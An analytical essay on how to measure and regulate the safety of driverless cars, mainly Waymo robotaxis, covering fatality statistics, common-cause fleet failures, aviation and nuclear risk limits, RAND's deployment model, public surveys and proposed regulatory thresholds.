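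The public accounts don't suggest that Waymo's driving caused any of the three deaths. The total may already be higher, because a crash involving two Waymo cars in Phoenix on 16 November 2026 left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). A count that included other companies and supervised test cars would also include Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed in Tempe in 2018 by an Uber test car with a safety driver at the wheel.

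### Three ways to count the same deaths

The first two deaths became the subject of a public dispute in January 2026. In the Bloomberg article *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026) cited a calculation by Matthew Raifman, a road-safety researcher at Berkeley. Waymo had by then driven 127 million miles, so two deaths amounted to one per 63.5 million miles, which is worse than the human figure of one per 80 million.

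The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers*, published later that month, objected that this compares two different quantities, a mistake similar to confusing crashes with crashed vehicles. Raifman's calculation counted each death fully against Waymo, while the human figure spreads each death over the miles of every vehicle on the road. The Argument estimates that a human-driven vehicle is in a fatal crash about once per 56 million miles, which is the figure to compare with Waymo's 63.5 million.

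Koopman prefers to divide each death by the number of vehicles in the crash. Waymo's share is then a third of the Tempe death and a seventh of the San Francisco one, for a total of about 0.47.

| Counting rule | Human miles per event | Waymo's rate at 127 million miles | Waymo's rate at 271 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole deaths for Waymo, shared deaths for people | 80 million | 26% higher | 41% lower |
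| Fatal crashes per vehicle involved | 56 million | 12% lower | 59% lower |
| Deaths divided among the vehicles | 80 million | 70% lower | 86% lower |

The top row is a mistake, but the other two are defensible. Counting vehicles involved matches the way Waymo counts injury crashes. Koopman argues that only his method, fractional counting, corresponds to a fleet's deaths divided by its miles. His argument has merit because if one company owned all seven cars in a pile-up, the seven shares would add up to one death. Waymo objects that fractional counts give more weight to crashes with fewer vehicles. Fractional counts also assign the stationary Waymo car in San Francisco the same share of the death as the Tesla that caused it.

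The data are insufficient under all of these rules. With two fatal crashes in 271 million miles, the 95% confidence interval for the middle row runs from 95% below the human rate to 49% above it. The Dallas crash, in which a man was thrown against the back of a car moving at 5 miles per hour, then added half a death under Koopman's rule and doubled Waymo's total. The human rates are also national and include freeways, so they are a rough match for a fleet that has driven mostly on city streets.

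Waymo says it doesn't report deaths separately because of this shortage of data. It includes them in "serious injury or worse", says it has already published a human benchmark for fatal crashes, and intends to add the comparison later. Zipper objects that serious-injury records are more likely to be incomplete than death records. Waymo is right that the numbers can't yet support a conclusion, but that is a weak reason to leave out the count, which it could publish with a wide confidence interval. People can already find the deaths in the news and will keep calculating rates from them, sometimes wrongly.

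Waymo may soon have driven enough to show a rate below one fatal crash per 56 million miles. With three fatal crashes, it would need about 430 million miles. At the pace of mid-2026, its cars would reach that distance in spring 2027, which would be enough if they were in no more fatal crashes.

### Using injuries or simulations instead

When there are too few deaths to draw a conclusion from, researchers often count a more common event with similar causes. The Argument defends this as standard statistical practice. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars are in far fewer crashes that injure people or set off airbags, so it would be surprising if they were more deadly.

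Waymo's record provides a rough test of how well serious injuries predict deaths. Over the same distance, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious injury or death, and at one fatal crash per 56 million miles, about 5 of those would have been fatal. If Waymo's involvement in fatal crashes were 95% below the human figure, as it was for serious-injury crashes, the expected number would be about 0.25. It had two, which would happen by chance only about 3% of the time. So the reduction in fatal crashes is probably less than 95%. That makes sense, since a car waiting at a red light cannot avoid a driver who hits it at 98 miles per hour. But this test depends on only two crashes and a national rate, and the result is still compatible with a large reduction.

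Injuries are a poorer guide to deaths if the AI system fails differently from people. Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 injury crashes, of which 1% are fatal, for 10 deaths. An automated fleet causes 200, but in 10 of them the software fails to detect an obstacle and the car hits it without braking. If half of those 10 crashes are fatal and 1% of the other 190 are, the fleet causes about 7 deaths. It therefore has 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers but only about 30% fewer deaths.

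Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, suggested to Zipper that passengers who feel safe in a robotaxi may not wear seat belts, which would make a given crash deadlier. Waymo requires seat belts, but the risk depends more on how many passengers comply. The ratio of deaths to injuries may also rise if robotaxis drive on fast roads more often.

Waymo also cites its simulations of the fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The simulated car avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The second result is better evidence of skill, because the first was almost guaranteed: the conflicts began with a speeding or drunk driver, and the simulated car doesn't speed or drive drunk.

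These simulations can estimate how many human-caused deaths the software would prevent, but not how many new deaths it would cause, because every crash in the set is one that human drivers had. If the software tended to drive into flooded underpasses, for example, none of the simulations would show it. Together, the injury record and the simulations make it likely that Waymo's cars are less deadly than human drivers in ordinary traffic, but they provide much less evidence about faults that have yet to appear.

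### A fault that every car shares

Ordinary crashes kill one or two people at a time, but a common-cause failure could kill far more at once. A fleet's good safety record can give no sign of this risk if no such failure has happened yet.

The fleet drives a billion miles a year, over which human drivers would cause 12 deaths. Its ordinary crashes kill 3 people a year. It also has a 1% chance each year of a shared fault that kills 1,000, perhaps a bad update that disables the brakes in thousands of cars at rush hour. Its expected toll is

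3 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 13 deaths a year

The fleet is therefore slightly more dangerous than human drivers. But the chance that the fault doesn't occur in ten years is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. In those ten years the fleet would have about 30 deaths, compared with 120 for human drivers, and a statistician would report a 75% reduction with a confidence interval of 64% to 83%. The calculation would be correct for ordinary crashes, which are the only kind in the data.

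More driving would barely help to rule out a shared fault. The rule of three still applies, but exposure is measured in years of operating the fleet. The fleet breaks even with people at a yearly chance of 0.9%, and it would take about 330 years without the fault to show with 95% confidence that the chance is lower than that. Ten years without it can only rule out a yearly chance above 26%. Doubling the number of cars would double the evidence about ordinary crashes, but a fault that strikes all the cars at once would still have only one chance a year to appear, and it would kill more people when it did.

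The 1% is made up, which is a fair objection to using such numbers to decide whether a fleet may operate. A low enough figure would make the fleet appear much safer than people, and a high enough one would let a critic block any technology. But the company can reduce the size of a disaster without knowing its probability. If it installs each update on 2% of its cars first, and a fatal fault appears before the rest receive the update, the death toll falls from 1,000 to 20 and the expected total from 13 to 3.2. This precaution works only for faults that come with an update, not for an old fault that a storm or power cut could trigger in every car in a city at once.

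No single defect can change how every human driver in a country behaves overnight, so human crash statistics reflect almost no risk of this kind. Human drivers do sometimes fail together, as in a pile-up in fog, but not because of a defect they all share. An AI system can match the average human crash rate and still add the risk that one defect makes many vehicles fail at once.

### The power cut, the floods and the freeway closure

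Robotaxis have already had several failures that affected many cars at once, though none was a mass disaster. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco turned off traffic lights, and many Waymo cars stopped and blocked major intersections. Waymo explained afterwards that its cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm this, and that these requests had piled up. The requests are mostly unrelated on an ordinary day, but in a blackout hundreds of cars need the same small group of staff at once.

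A stopped car rarely injures anyone, so the episode hardly affects Waymo's crash record. But similar street blockages could be deadly if they delayed ambulances during an earthquake or a large fire, when power cuts are also likely.

In 2026 Waymo recalled its whole fleet of nearly 3,800 robotaxis because they all had a software fault that could let them drive into floodwater. Less than two weeks later, a Waymo became stranded on a flooded street in Atlanta and the fire department had to respond, which suggests that the first remedy was incomplete. This account comes from the Witherite Law Group, a Dallas law firm that campaigns against Waymo, but it is specific enough to check.

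The most serious response from a regulator came on 11 November 2026, when California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that several of the cars had entered a construction closure on a California freeway, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. After the ban, Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide, the second such pause that year. Its cars continued to operate on city streets.

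Waymo says nobody crashed or got hurt, so the incidents would add nothing to a count of injuries. The ban was still reasonable. Several cars made similar mistakes, which makes a shared fault more likely than bad luck, and people work on foot inside such closures. A car at 65 miles per hour has nearly seven times the kinetic energy of one at 25. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so the regulator could not have used it to judge freeway safety. The ban presumably sent some passengers back to human-driven cars on the freeway, and nobody has published the figures needed to tell whether that made them safer.

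### The dispute over errors people would not make

Zipper's article lists failures of this sort as a reason to doubt that robotaxis are safer. It mentions floodwater, the power cut, and a Waymo that drove through a police operation where officers had their guns drawn. Liu told Zipper that roughly 95% of the situations in which an automated vehicle crashes or needs a person to take over are routine for a human driver.

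The worst example involved Waymo's former rival Cruise. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. A person would probably have stopped, but the robotaxi drove another 20 feet to the kerb with the pedestrian pinned beneath it. General Motors closed Cruise the following year.

The Argument replies that a list of strange errors isn't useful without their rates. Robotaxis also avoid errors that people make constantly, such as driving drunk, and a pedestrian's safety depends on all errors combined. Overall, Waymo's cars endanger people roughly 80% to 90% less often than human drivers do. The Argument adds that people drive into floodwater too, and that a city deciding whether to admit Waymo has no reason to hold Cruise's record against it.

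Zipper's article reported that Liu had seen no unbiased and transparent analysis of robotaxi safety, and it concluded that nobody knows whether a robotaxi trip is more likely to end in a crash. That conclusion was too strong for Waymo in January. It is harder to defend now that IIHS has published its own analysis, which found that Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people do. The crash count already includes strange errors that injure someone, so treating them as a separate objection counts them twice.

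But The Argument's reply works only for errors common enough to appear in the count. Koopman made the stronger point when he told Zipper that a bad update could turn the cars into a "death machine" next Tuesday, whatever their record last year. He wants companies to "reset the odometer" after major updates. Taken literally, this would make deaths unusable as evidence, because at Waymo's mid-2026 pace each version would need 16 months without a fatal crash to pass RAND's test, and companies update far more often than that. A more practical version would reset the count for common outcomes, such as crashes that deploy an airbag, and rely on tests and staged releases to guard against disasters.

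Unfamiliar errors are most useful as warnings. Someone designing a test for human drivers would not think to check whether they know to turn round when they see armed police. When an AI system fails at something so easy, its testers learn that their list of dangerous situations was incomplete and that every other car in the fleet probably has the same flaw. The Argument is right about how dangerous Waymo's cars have been so far. Zipper's examples are better evidence of what could still go wrong, though the article uses them mainly to question Waymo's record.

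### Absolute limits in aviation and nuclear power

Some industries limit catastrophic risk without a human baseline. Nobody can do the work of a jet's flight-control computer or a reactor's cooling system by hand, so there is no human failure rate to match. Regulators instead set a maximum probability of catastrophic failure.

For large airliners, American and European guidance says that any failure that would cause a catastrophic accident should have a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The number came from past experience. Airliners once had roughly one serious accident per million flight hours, and about a tenth of those resulted from failures of the aircraft's systems. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible failures of this kind and divided the risk among them:

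1/1,000,000 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Manufacturers can't confirm a rate of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours by flying. Under the rule of three, they would need 3 billion failure-free hours, which would take a thousand aircraft about a thousand years. They instead calculate the probability from the failure rates of individual parts and the number of backups. Suppose a system has two channels, each of which fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, the probability that both channels fail in the same hour is one in 10 billion, a tenth of the limit. If just 1% of failures affect both channels, the probability rises to about one in 10 million, 100 times the limit. Engineers therefore look hard for shared causes, and the rules also forbid designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic.

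Such an analysis can fail if it starts from a wrong assumption, as it did for the Boeing 737 MAX. The plane's flight-control software could push the nose down because of a false reading from one sensor, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The 737 MAX had been in airline service for about 17 months without a fatal accident when the first one crashed in October 2018. A second crashed in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the entire fleet.

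Nuclear regulators compare a plant's risk with the other dangers people face. Under a policy adopted in 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission aims to keep the risk of sudden death from a reactor accident, for people living near a plant, below 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. A common working target is less than one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Britain also has a target for the yearly chance that accidents at a nuclear site kill 100 people or more, which should be below one in 100,000 and ideally below one in 10 million. The invented fleet's 1% yearly chance of killing 1,000 people would be a thousand times the one-in-100,000 figure.

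The nuclear record is also a reason to distrust calculated probabilities. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima account for five wrecked reactors in about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, or one per 4,000 reactor-years. Three of the five melted down at Fukushima in 2011, after one tsunami disabled nearly all of the site's many backup generators, most of which stood where the wave could reach them.

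### Could AI systems have such limits?

A regulator could easily write a limit of this kind for AI, such as requiring that the yearly chance of an automated fleet killing 100 people through a single fault be below one in 100,000. The limit should apply to the whole fleet per year, because a rate per hour would be the same for a thousand separate deaths as for a thousand on one afternoon. Aviation's limit for all system failures, one catastrophic failure in 10 million hours, can also seem stricter than it is when applied to driving. At 25 miles per hour, it is one in 250 million miles, only about three times better than the human rate of one death per 80 million.

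Showing that an AI system meets the limit is much harder. Aviation's calculation requires a list of the ways a system can fail, a failure rate for each part, and good reasons to think the backups fail independently. A neural network trained on driving data has no parts with known failure rates. Waymo discovered its problems with floodwater and construction closures through incidents, so nobody had a complete list of failures either. A second copy of the same model, used as a backup, will probably miss the same things as the first.

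Even aviation doesn't assign a failure probability to ordinary software. Its rules instead require more rigorous development and testing where an error would be more dangerous. AI developers could adopt this practice now, along with aviation's ban on single points of failure. For example, they could give a self-driving car a simple emergency-braking system that uses different sensors and code from the main driving system.

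General-purpose models raise a further difficulty because the rule of three assumes that failures arrive at random, while someone who wants a model's help with an attack can keep searching for a request that works. A million harmless conversations are therefore weak evidence about what will happen when the next person tries to cause harm. Putting an upper limit on the probability of this kind of failure would require estimating how many capable attackers there are and how hard they will try, which is closer to intelligence analysis than to engineering.

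A strict limit could also lead to more deaths. Suppose the invented fleet's yearly chance of the shared fault were 0.1% instead of 1%. The fleet would then cause an expected 4 deaths a year, compared with 12 for human drivers, but its chance of the fault would still be 100 times the British nuclear figure. A regulator who enforced that figure would accept 8 more expected deaths a year to avoid a small chance of losing 1,000 people at once. That would be hard to justify if the 0.1% were reliable. But confirming it from experience would take about 3,000 years without the fault, so the company would be asking the regulator to trust its estimate. The best argument for a strict limit is that such an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

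## How much better than people an AI system should be

A regulator with a fair comparison and a limit on rare disasters still has to decide how good a system's everyday record must be. The most lenient rule is that the system must be no worse than what it replaces. According to RAND, US law applies this rule to vehicles that depart from federal design standards, letting a manufacturer sell a limited number if it shows that they are as safe as vehicles that comply. In 2004, three manufacturers sold motorcycles this way with the rear brake on the left handlebar instead of under the right foot. Non-inferiority trials in medicine even allow a somewhat worse result, such as the 20% increase in interval cancers that Sweden's breast-screening trial would have tolerated.

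A stricter rule requires improvement by a fixed factor. If a system must be k times as safe as people, it has to reduce harm by

1 − 1/k

A system that is twice as safe as people causes 50% less harm, one that is five times as safe causes 80% less, and one that is ten times as safe causes 90% less. Going from five to ten times as safe prevents only another 10% of the harm people cause.

A third kind of rule makes a system pass several tests at once. Families for Safe Streets, a US group founded by people whose relatives were killed or badly hurt in crashes, proposed one in *Safety First, Always* (June 2026). An automated fleet's death, injury and crash rates would have to be at least ten times lower than human drivers' on average, and no higher than human drivers' in any single set of operating conditions. The second requirement would stop a company from using excellent freeway results to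 offset poor ones in a difficult district. The group argues in Streetsblog's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) that requiring automated cars only to match human drivers is like requiring a new seat belt only to perform as well as no seat belt.

Koopman and Widen explain that British safety regulation mainly uses the rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", which involves no human baseline. A company has to adopt every precaution unless its cost is grossly out of proportion to the risk it removes. A self-driving car ten times safer than human drivers could fail this test because its maker left out a cheap fix.

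### RAND's case for early deployment

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared the estimated effects of allowing automated cars to be sold once they are 10% safer than the average driver with those of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

Their model does not forecast how quickly people will buy the cars or how quickly the cars will improve. As Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain, the user supplies those assumptions, and the model calculates deaths each year with and without automated cars. In simplified form:

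lives saved in a year = deaths without automated cars × their share of miles × their reduction in the death rate

Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of them.

| | Early launch | Late launch |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at launch | 10% better than the average driver | nearly perfect |
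| Cars become about 90% safer | by 2035 | by launch |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | 2060 | 2070 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Launching autonomous vehicles early saved more lives than waiting in every scenario over the long term, and in most scenarios over the short term. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* reports that an earlier launch could save thousands of lives over 15 years and hundreds of thousands over 30.

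A simpler invented example shows where such savings come from. Suppose 40,000 people would die on the roads each year without automated cars. Once automated cars launch, their share of all miles driven rises by 2 percentage points a year. They are 10% safer than people for the next five years and 80% safer after that, regardless of when they launch. Launching now instead of in five years saves about 1,200 lives during those five years. It saves another 80,000 over the following 25 years, because the earlier launch keeps the automated share of miles 10 percentage points higher throughout.

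Nearly all the benefit therefore comes after the cars are good, and it depends on the late fleet never catching up. If the late fleet closed the gap steadily over ten years, the benefit would shrink to about 16,000 lives saved. If a public backlash in year five froze the early fleet's share for six years but didn't affect the late fleet, launching early would cause about 5,000 more deaths over the whole period than launching late.

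### How RAND's assumptions have held up

Kalra and Groves assumed that self-driving cars improve mainly by driving a lot on public roads, and thought it implausible that they could improve quickly without widespread deployment. Brad Ideas' *The utilitarian math overwhelming says we should be aggressive in robocar development* similarly describes a technology that improves faster when its developers take more risk.

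Waymo's record is evidence against the strong form of this assumption. After 7.1 million driverless miles, about as far as Americans drive in 70 seconds, the company's cars already had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The system had evidently learned a great deal from simulation and from test drives with a person at the wheel. But this result covers injuries on city streets, not deaths or freeway driving. Waymo also discovered its cars' problems with school buses, floodwater and construction closures only after the cars encountered these on public roads. A small fleet can apparently learn to avoid ordinary crashes, while some rare faults appear only when the fleet grows. This supports expanding gradually more than it supports mass-selling a car that is 10% safer than people.

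The scenarios also assume that the safety threshold determines the launch date. But no such car went on general sale in 2020, even though the United States has no federal approval process that could have blocked it before release. The difficulty and cost of building a working car probably mattered more.

The other assumption that could change the result is about public reaction. Kalra herself warned that a backlash against even a relatively safe car "could grind the industry to a halt", and thought the best threshold was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, the backlash led General Motors to close the company, but Waymo kept growing and the industry has so far continued.

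That is only mildly reassuring about cars that are 10% safer than human drivers, because Waymo's cars are much safer than that. If cars that were 10% safer drove a tenth of American miles, about 3,600 people a year would die in their crashes, or ten a day. About 4,000 would have died if people had driven the same distance, but nobody could identify the 400 who were saved.

RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband had co-founded a self-driving company and said this had not influenced the work. The model's arithmetic is sound regardless. It strongly supports not waiting for near-perfect systems, but does little to justify choosing 10% in particular.

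### What the public asks for

Researchers can estimate an acceptable level of risk without asking people to say how many times safer than humans a system should be. For *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, Liu, Wang and Vincent randomly assigned about 1,050 people in South Korea and China to consider either human-driven or self-driving cars. Each person rated a series of risks, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people, from "never accept" to "fully accept". The researchers worked out how acceptance fell as the risk rose, then compared the risks that the same share of each group would accept. A ratio of 4 between those risks means that people would accept only a quarter as much risk from self-driving cars as from human-driven ones.

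| Type of harm | South Korea | China |
|---|---|---|
| Property damage | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| Death | 5.5 | 4.7 |

Liu and colleagues summarise the result for deaths as showing that people want self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe. In a follow-up, they told 120 young Koreans that a self-driving taxi was five times as safe as the average driver. These participants accepted its risk as readily as another group had accepted the risk of an ordinary taxi (4.61 against 4.62 on a ten-point scale), but they felt more fear.

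People's opinions of their own driving raise the level of safety they demand from self-driving cars. Nees (2019), in *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, surveyed US drivers online and found that most rated themselves safer than average. Most also wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they rated themselves before they would ride in one, buy one or allow one on public roads. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, argue that this illusion of superiority, together with a general distrust of algorithms, could lead people to reject even very safe cars.

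Some of that reluctance is rational. The MIT Press Reader's *Who's Afraid of Driverless Cars?* points out that a car that has 10% fewer accidents than average drivers would put a much better driver at greater risk. If one driver in ten crashes five times as often as the rest, the other nine really are better than average, and a car that crashes 10% less often than average would crash 26% more often than they do.

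### Should the answers bind a regulator?

The best argument for following such surveys is that automated cars put people at risk without their consent. Unlike a patient, who can usually refuse an AI diagnosis, a pedestrian can't choose who or what drives the cars nearby. A regulator who ignores public demands may also provoke the backlash that Kalra feared.

The answers make a poor legal threshold, however, because people also reject the risks they already live with. A government that treated the answers as binding would have to ban human driving. Half of the Korean participants would accept no more than about 1 death a year per 100,000 people from human driving, when the actual rate was 8.5. In China the actual rate was about 90 times what half the participants would accept.

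The better-than-average effect is also a reason for someone not to buy a self-driving car, but it doesn't justify forbidding other people from buying one. Whether the car makes a pedestrian safer depends on how it compares with the person who would otherwise be driving, not on how well the pedestrian drives. Over many encounters, that person is the average driver.

The participants were also judging tiny probabilities for a technology they had never used, and the samples did not represent either country. Liu and colleagues found that lower trust, rather than fear, explained the lower acceptance of a self-driving car with an average driver's record. If that is right, publishing reliable data might narrow the gap without any change in the cars. The researchers say their proposed risk levels are not for immediate regulatory use. Surveys like theirs are most useful for predicting how the public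 will react to a safety threshold, and the results suggest that "slightly better than average" would be hard to defend after the first bad crash.

### Koopman's constraints

In May 2026 Koopman argued that lower total harm is necessary but not enough. To show why, he imagines a fleet that cuts annual US road deaths from 40,000 to 10,000, but all 10,000 victims are children on school crossings. Human drivers kill about 7,500 pedestrians of all ages each year, so the fleet would save many lives while creating a new danger for one group. Koopman calls such a concentration of harm a risk hot spot. In a second thought experiment, wealthy robotaxi passengers face no risk and pedestrian deaths triple, yet total deaths still fall by more than 40%.

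He rejects any single score, even one that gives pedestrian deaths extra weight. With a single score, a company could use a good result for one group to make up for a bad result for another, and somebody would have to decide how many instances of running a red light equal one saved passenger. He proposes separate minimums instead, an approach that the economist Herbert Simon called "satisficing". Exceeding one minimum doesn't make up for missing another, just as extra air can't replace missing water for someone in a sealed room.

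| Constraint | What an automated fleet would have to show |
|---|---|
| Positive risk balance | No more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles |
| Defensive driving | Avoids crashes as well as a competent commercial driver |
| No risk transfer | No substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group |
| No unreasonable risk | No unresolved defect of the kind that leads to a recall |
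| Road rules | Breaks them only where a reasonable driver would |
| No negligence | Does nothing that could cost a person their licence |
| Industry standards | Follows the relevant safety standards |
| Whole transport system | Does not raise harm per head by adding traffic or weakening public transport |

The list combines several human baselines, from the comparable driver to the skilled professional. But Koopman doesn't require a fleet to be several times safer than people. Once a fleet meets every minimum, he sees no reason to hold it back until it improves further. His requirement for average crash rates is therefore much easier to meet than the tenfold rule.

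### The cost of adding constraints

Critics can reply that every extra requirement gives a life-saving system another way to fail. Suppose a fleet truly meets all eight constraints but has an independent 5% chance of failing each test through bad luck. It then has about a 34% chance of failing at least one.

Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a neurosurgeon who compares driverless cars to a drug so effective that researchers end its trial early, because it would be unethical to keep giving anyone a placebo. The comparison has some force. If regulators suspended Waymo's whole fleet for three months and human drivers took over its trips, there would be about ten more crashes with a serious injury or death, based on Waymo's own figures and its mid-2026 pace.

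Doctors who end a trial early have learned only about patients like those in the trial, and Waymo's results likewise provide little evidence about freeway driving. A regulator can also enforce most of Koopman's constraints without stopping a whole fleet, for example by keeping the vehicles away from school buses or off freeways until the company fixes a fault. The harm from delay is then limited to the restricted trips.

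The constraint on the whole transport system is the hardest to defend as an absolute minimum, because harm per person doesn't account for the value of new trips. A reader of Koopman's essay replied that society would not accept a strictly enforced 40 mph limit on interstate highways, even though it would reduce crashes.

### When total deaths fall and pedestrian deaths rise

In a hypothetical country, human drivers kill 800 vehicle occupants and 200 pedestrians a year. An automated fleet that replaced all these drivers would kill 150 occupants and 250 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall by 60%, from 1,000 to 400, but pedestrian deaths would rise by 25%.

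| Rule | Requirement in this country | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No worse than people in total | 1,000 deaths or fewer | passes |
| Twice as safe | 500 or fewer | passes |
| Four to five times as safe | at most 200 to 250 | fails |
| Ten times as safe | 100 or fewer | fails |
| No group at greater risk | at most 200 pedestrian and 800 occupant deaths | fails |
| As safe as reasonably practicable | every precaution with a proportionate cost | depends on the fixes available |

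Suppose the cars could prevent 60 of the pedestrian deaths by driving more slowly on busy streets, and the longer journeys would cost the country $120 million a year. That is $2 million per life saved, which many rich countries would consider worth paying, so the last rule would require the change. Pedestrian deaths would fall to 190, and the fleet would no longer put any group at greater risk. If the same change cost $12 billion, or $200 million per life, the rule would probably not require it, and pedestrians would remain worse off.

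The Families for Safe Streets rule rejects this fleet only because it isn't ten times safer. The rule's second requirement compares operating conditions, not groups of people. If total deaths fell by 60% in every district, the fleet would satisfy that requirement even though more pedestrians died in each one.

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020), by an expert group appointed by the European Commission, recommends that no category of road user face more risk than under a human benchmark. The group would apply this rule separately to each new model or update, and would not let benefits such as less congestion compensate for more injuries. It also suggests designing cars to reduce existing inequalities, for instance by giving cyclists more room, as long as harm to other road users stays below its current level. In the invented country, a change that killed 20 more occupants but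 saved 40 pedestrians could be acceptable under these recommendations, because occupants would still be much safer than today.

The ban on risk transfer, applied without exceptions, could leave far more people to die than it saves. If the fleet had no workable fix, refusing it would spare 50 pedestrians a year and leave 650 occupants to die. Many people who accept Koopman's school-crossing example would hesitate to refuse the fleet. Pedestrians are often passengers too, and most residents would be safer overall with the fleet. But someone who never travels by car would bear more risk for the sake of others' safety. The most defensible response is to require every workable fix first and keep the fleet off the streets where pedestrians fare worst. If a substantial transfer of risk remained, elected representatives should have to approve it openly, so that it isn't hidden by an average.

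This kind of rule is hard to enforce when there are few deaths. In a city a tenth the size of the country, the fleet would kill about 25 pedestrians a year instead of 20. The 95% confidence interval for 25 deaths runs from 16 to 37, which includes 20, so a year's data could not show that pedestrians were worse off.

Andrew Miller, who contributed to the Families for Safe Streets framework, raises the same problem in Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* (2026). He would judge driving in each set of operating conditions by injuries, crashes, insurance claims and illegal driving instead of deaths, with agreed definitions and minimum sample sizes. This would greatly reduce the miles needed to compare a system with human drivers. The human rate in Waymo's benchmark is about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles, so a fleet with no injury crashes would need only 800,000 miles to show that its rate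 is lower. A fleet with no deaths would need 275 million miles to show that its death rate is lower.

### Should the standard rise?

A standard fixed at today's human death rate would become lax as human driving improved. US road deaths per mile have fallen by nearly two thirds since the mid-1970s, so a regulator still using the rate from that time could approve a fleet nearly three times as deadly as current drivers.

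Updating the baseline also prevents what Koopman and Widen call a risk subsidy. In their example, automated cars have 10% fewer deaths than the average car, but only because they all have automatic emergency braking. A person driving the same car would do better than the computer. They cite an analysis by Goodall in which early users of one automation feature crashed an estimated 11% more often with it on than off, after adjustment. Comparing automated cars with human-driven cars that have equally modern equipment would reveal when the computer drives worse than a person. It would also make the standard stricter as ordinary cars improved.

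Better AI is another reason to raise the standard. Once one company has shown that an 80% reduction is achievable, a competitor will find it hard to argue that 20% is the best anyone could reasonably do. Miller thinks a good threshold is one that some systems meet and others don't, and he says Waymo already meets the threshold of ten times as safe as people. The available figures support this only for serious-injury crashes, where the 94% reduction he cites is a factor of about 17. The 82% reduction in injury crashes is a factor of 5.6, and the 68% reduction in reportable crashes that IIHS found is a factor of 3.1. As written, the rule would keep even Waymo out of full-scale deployment. The framework would let companies that fall short run supervised pilots at lower thresholds, such as two and four times as safe as people.

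Raising the standard to match the safest AI system can increase harm. Suppose human drivers have 4 injury crashes per million miles, the safest fleet has 0.8 and a new fleet has 2. Banning the new fleet reduces crashes if all its passengers switch to the safest fleet, but increases them if more than about 38% of its miles return to human drivers and the rest go to the safest fleet. A regulator should therefore tighten the standard when safer systems can take over the trips, and give competitors enough notice to improve.

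The same reasoning applies when few human drivers remain. Those who still drive may be unusually skilled or have the oldest cars, and neither group would represent the drivers that automation replaced. Regulators could then compare each new system with the best widely available system, and keep the last representative human baseline as a minimum.

### Who should set it

Companies have the best data but an obvious interest in an easy test. The European expert group wants companies to state their benchmarks for now, and policymakers to define a common set later with help from researchers and the public. In *Ethics of automated vehicles* (2020), the European Transport Safety Council welcomed the group's work but wanted the group to take a stronger position on the safety baseline. Families for Safe Streets wants regulators, not companies, to decide when a fleet moves from one stage of testing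 to the next.

Engineers and statisticians can estimate how many people each rule would save and how long it would take to check, but they have no special authority to decide how much extra risk a pedestrian should bear for a passenger's benefit. Britain leaves that decision to ministers and Parliament, while the United States has mostly relied on companies, state permits and recalls after something goes wrong. Britain's approach is slower, but it requires someone accountable to voters to choose the standard before the cars arrive.
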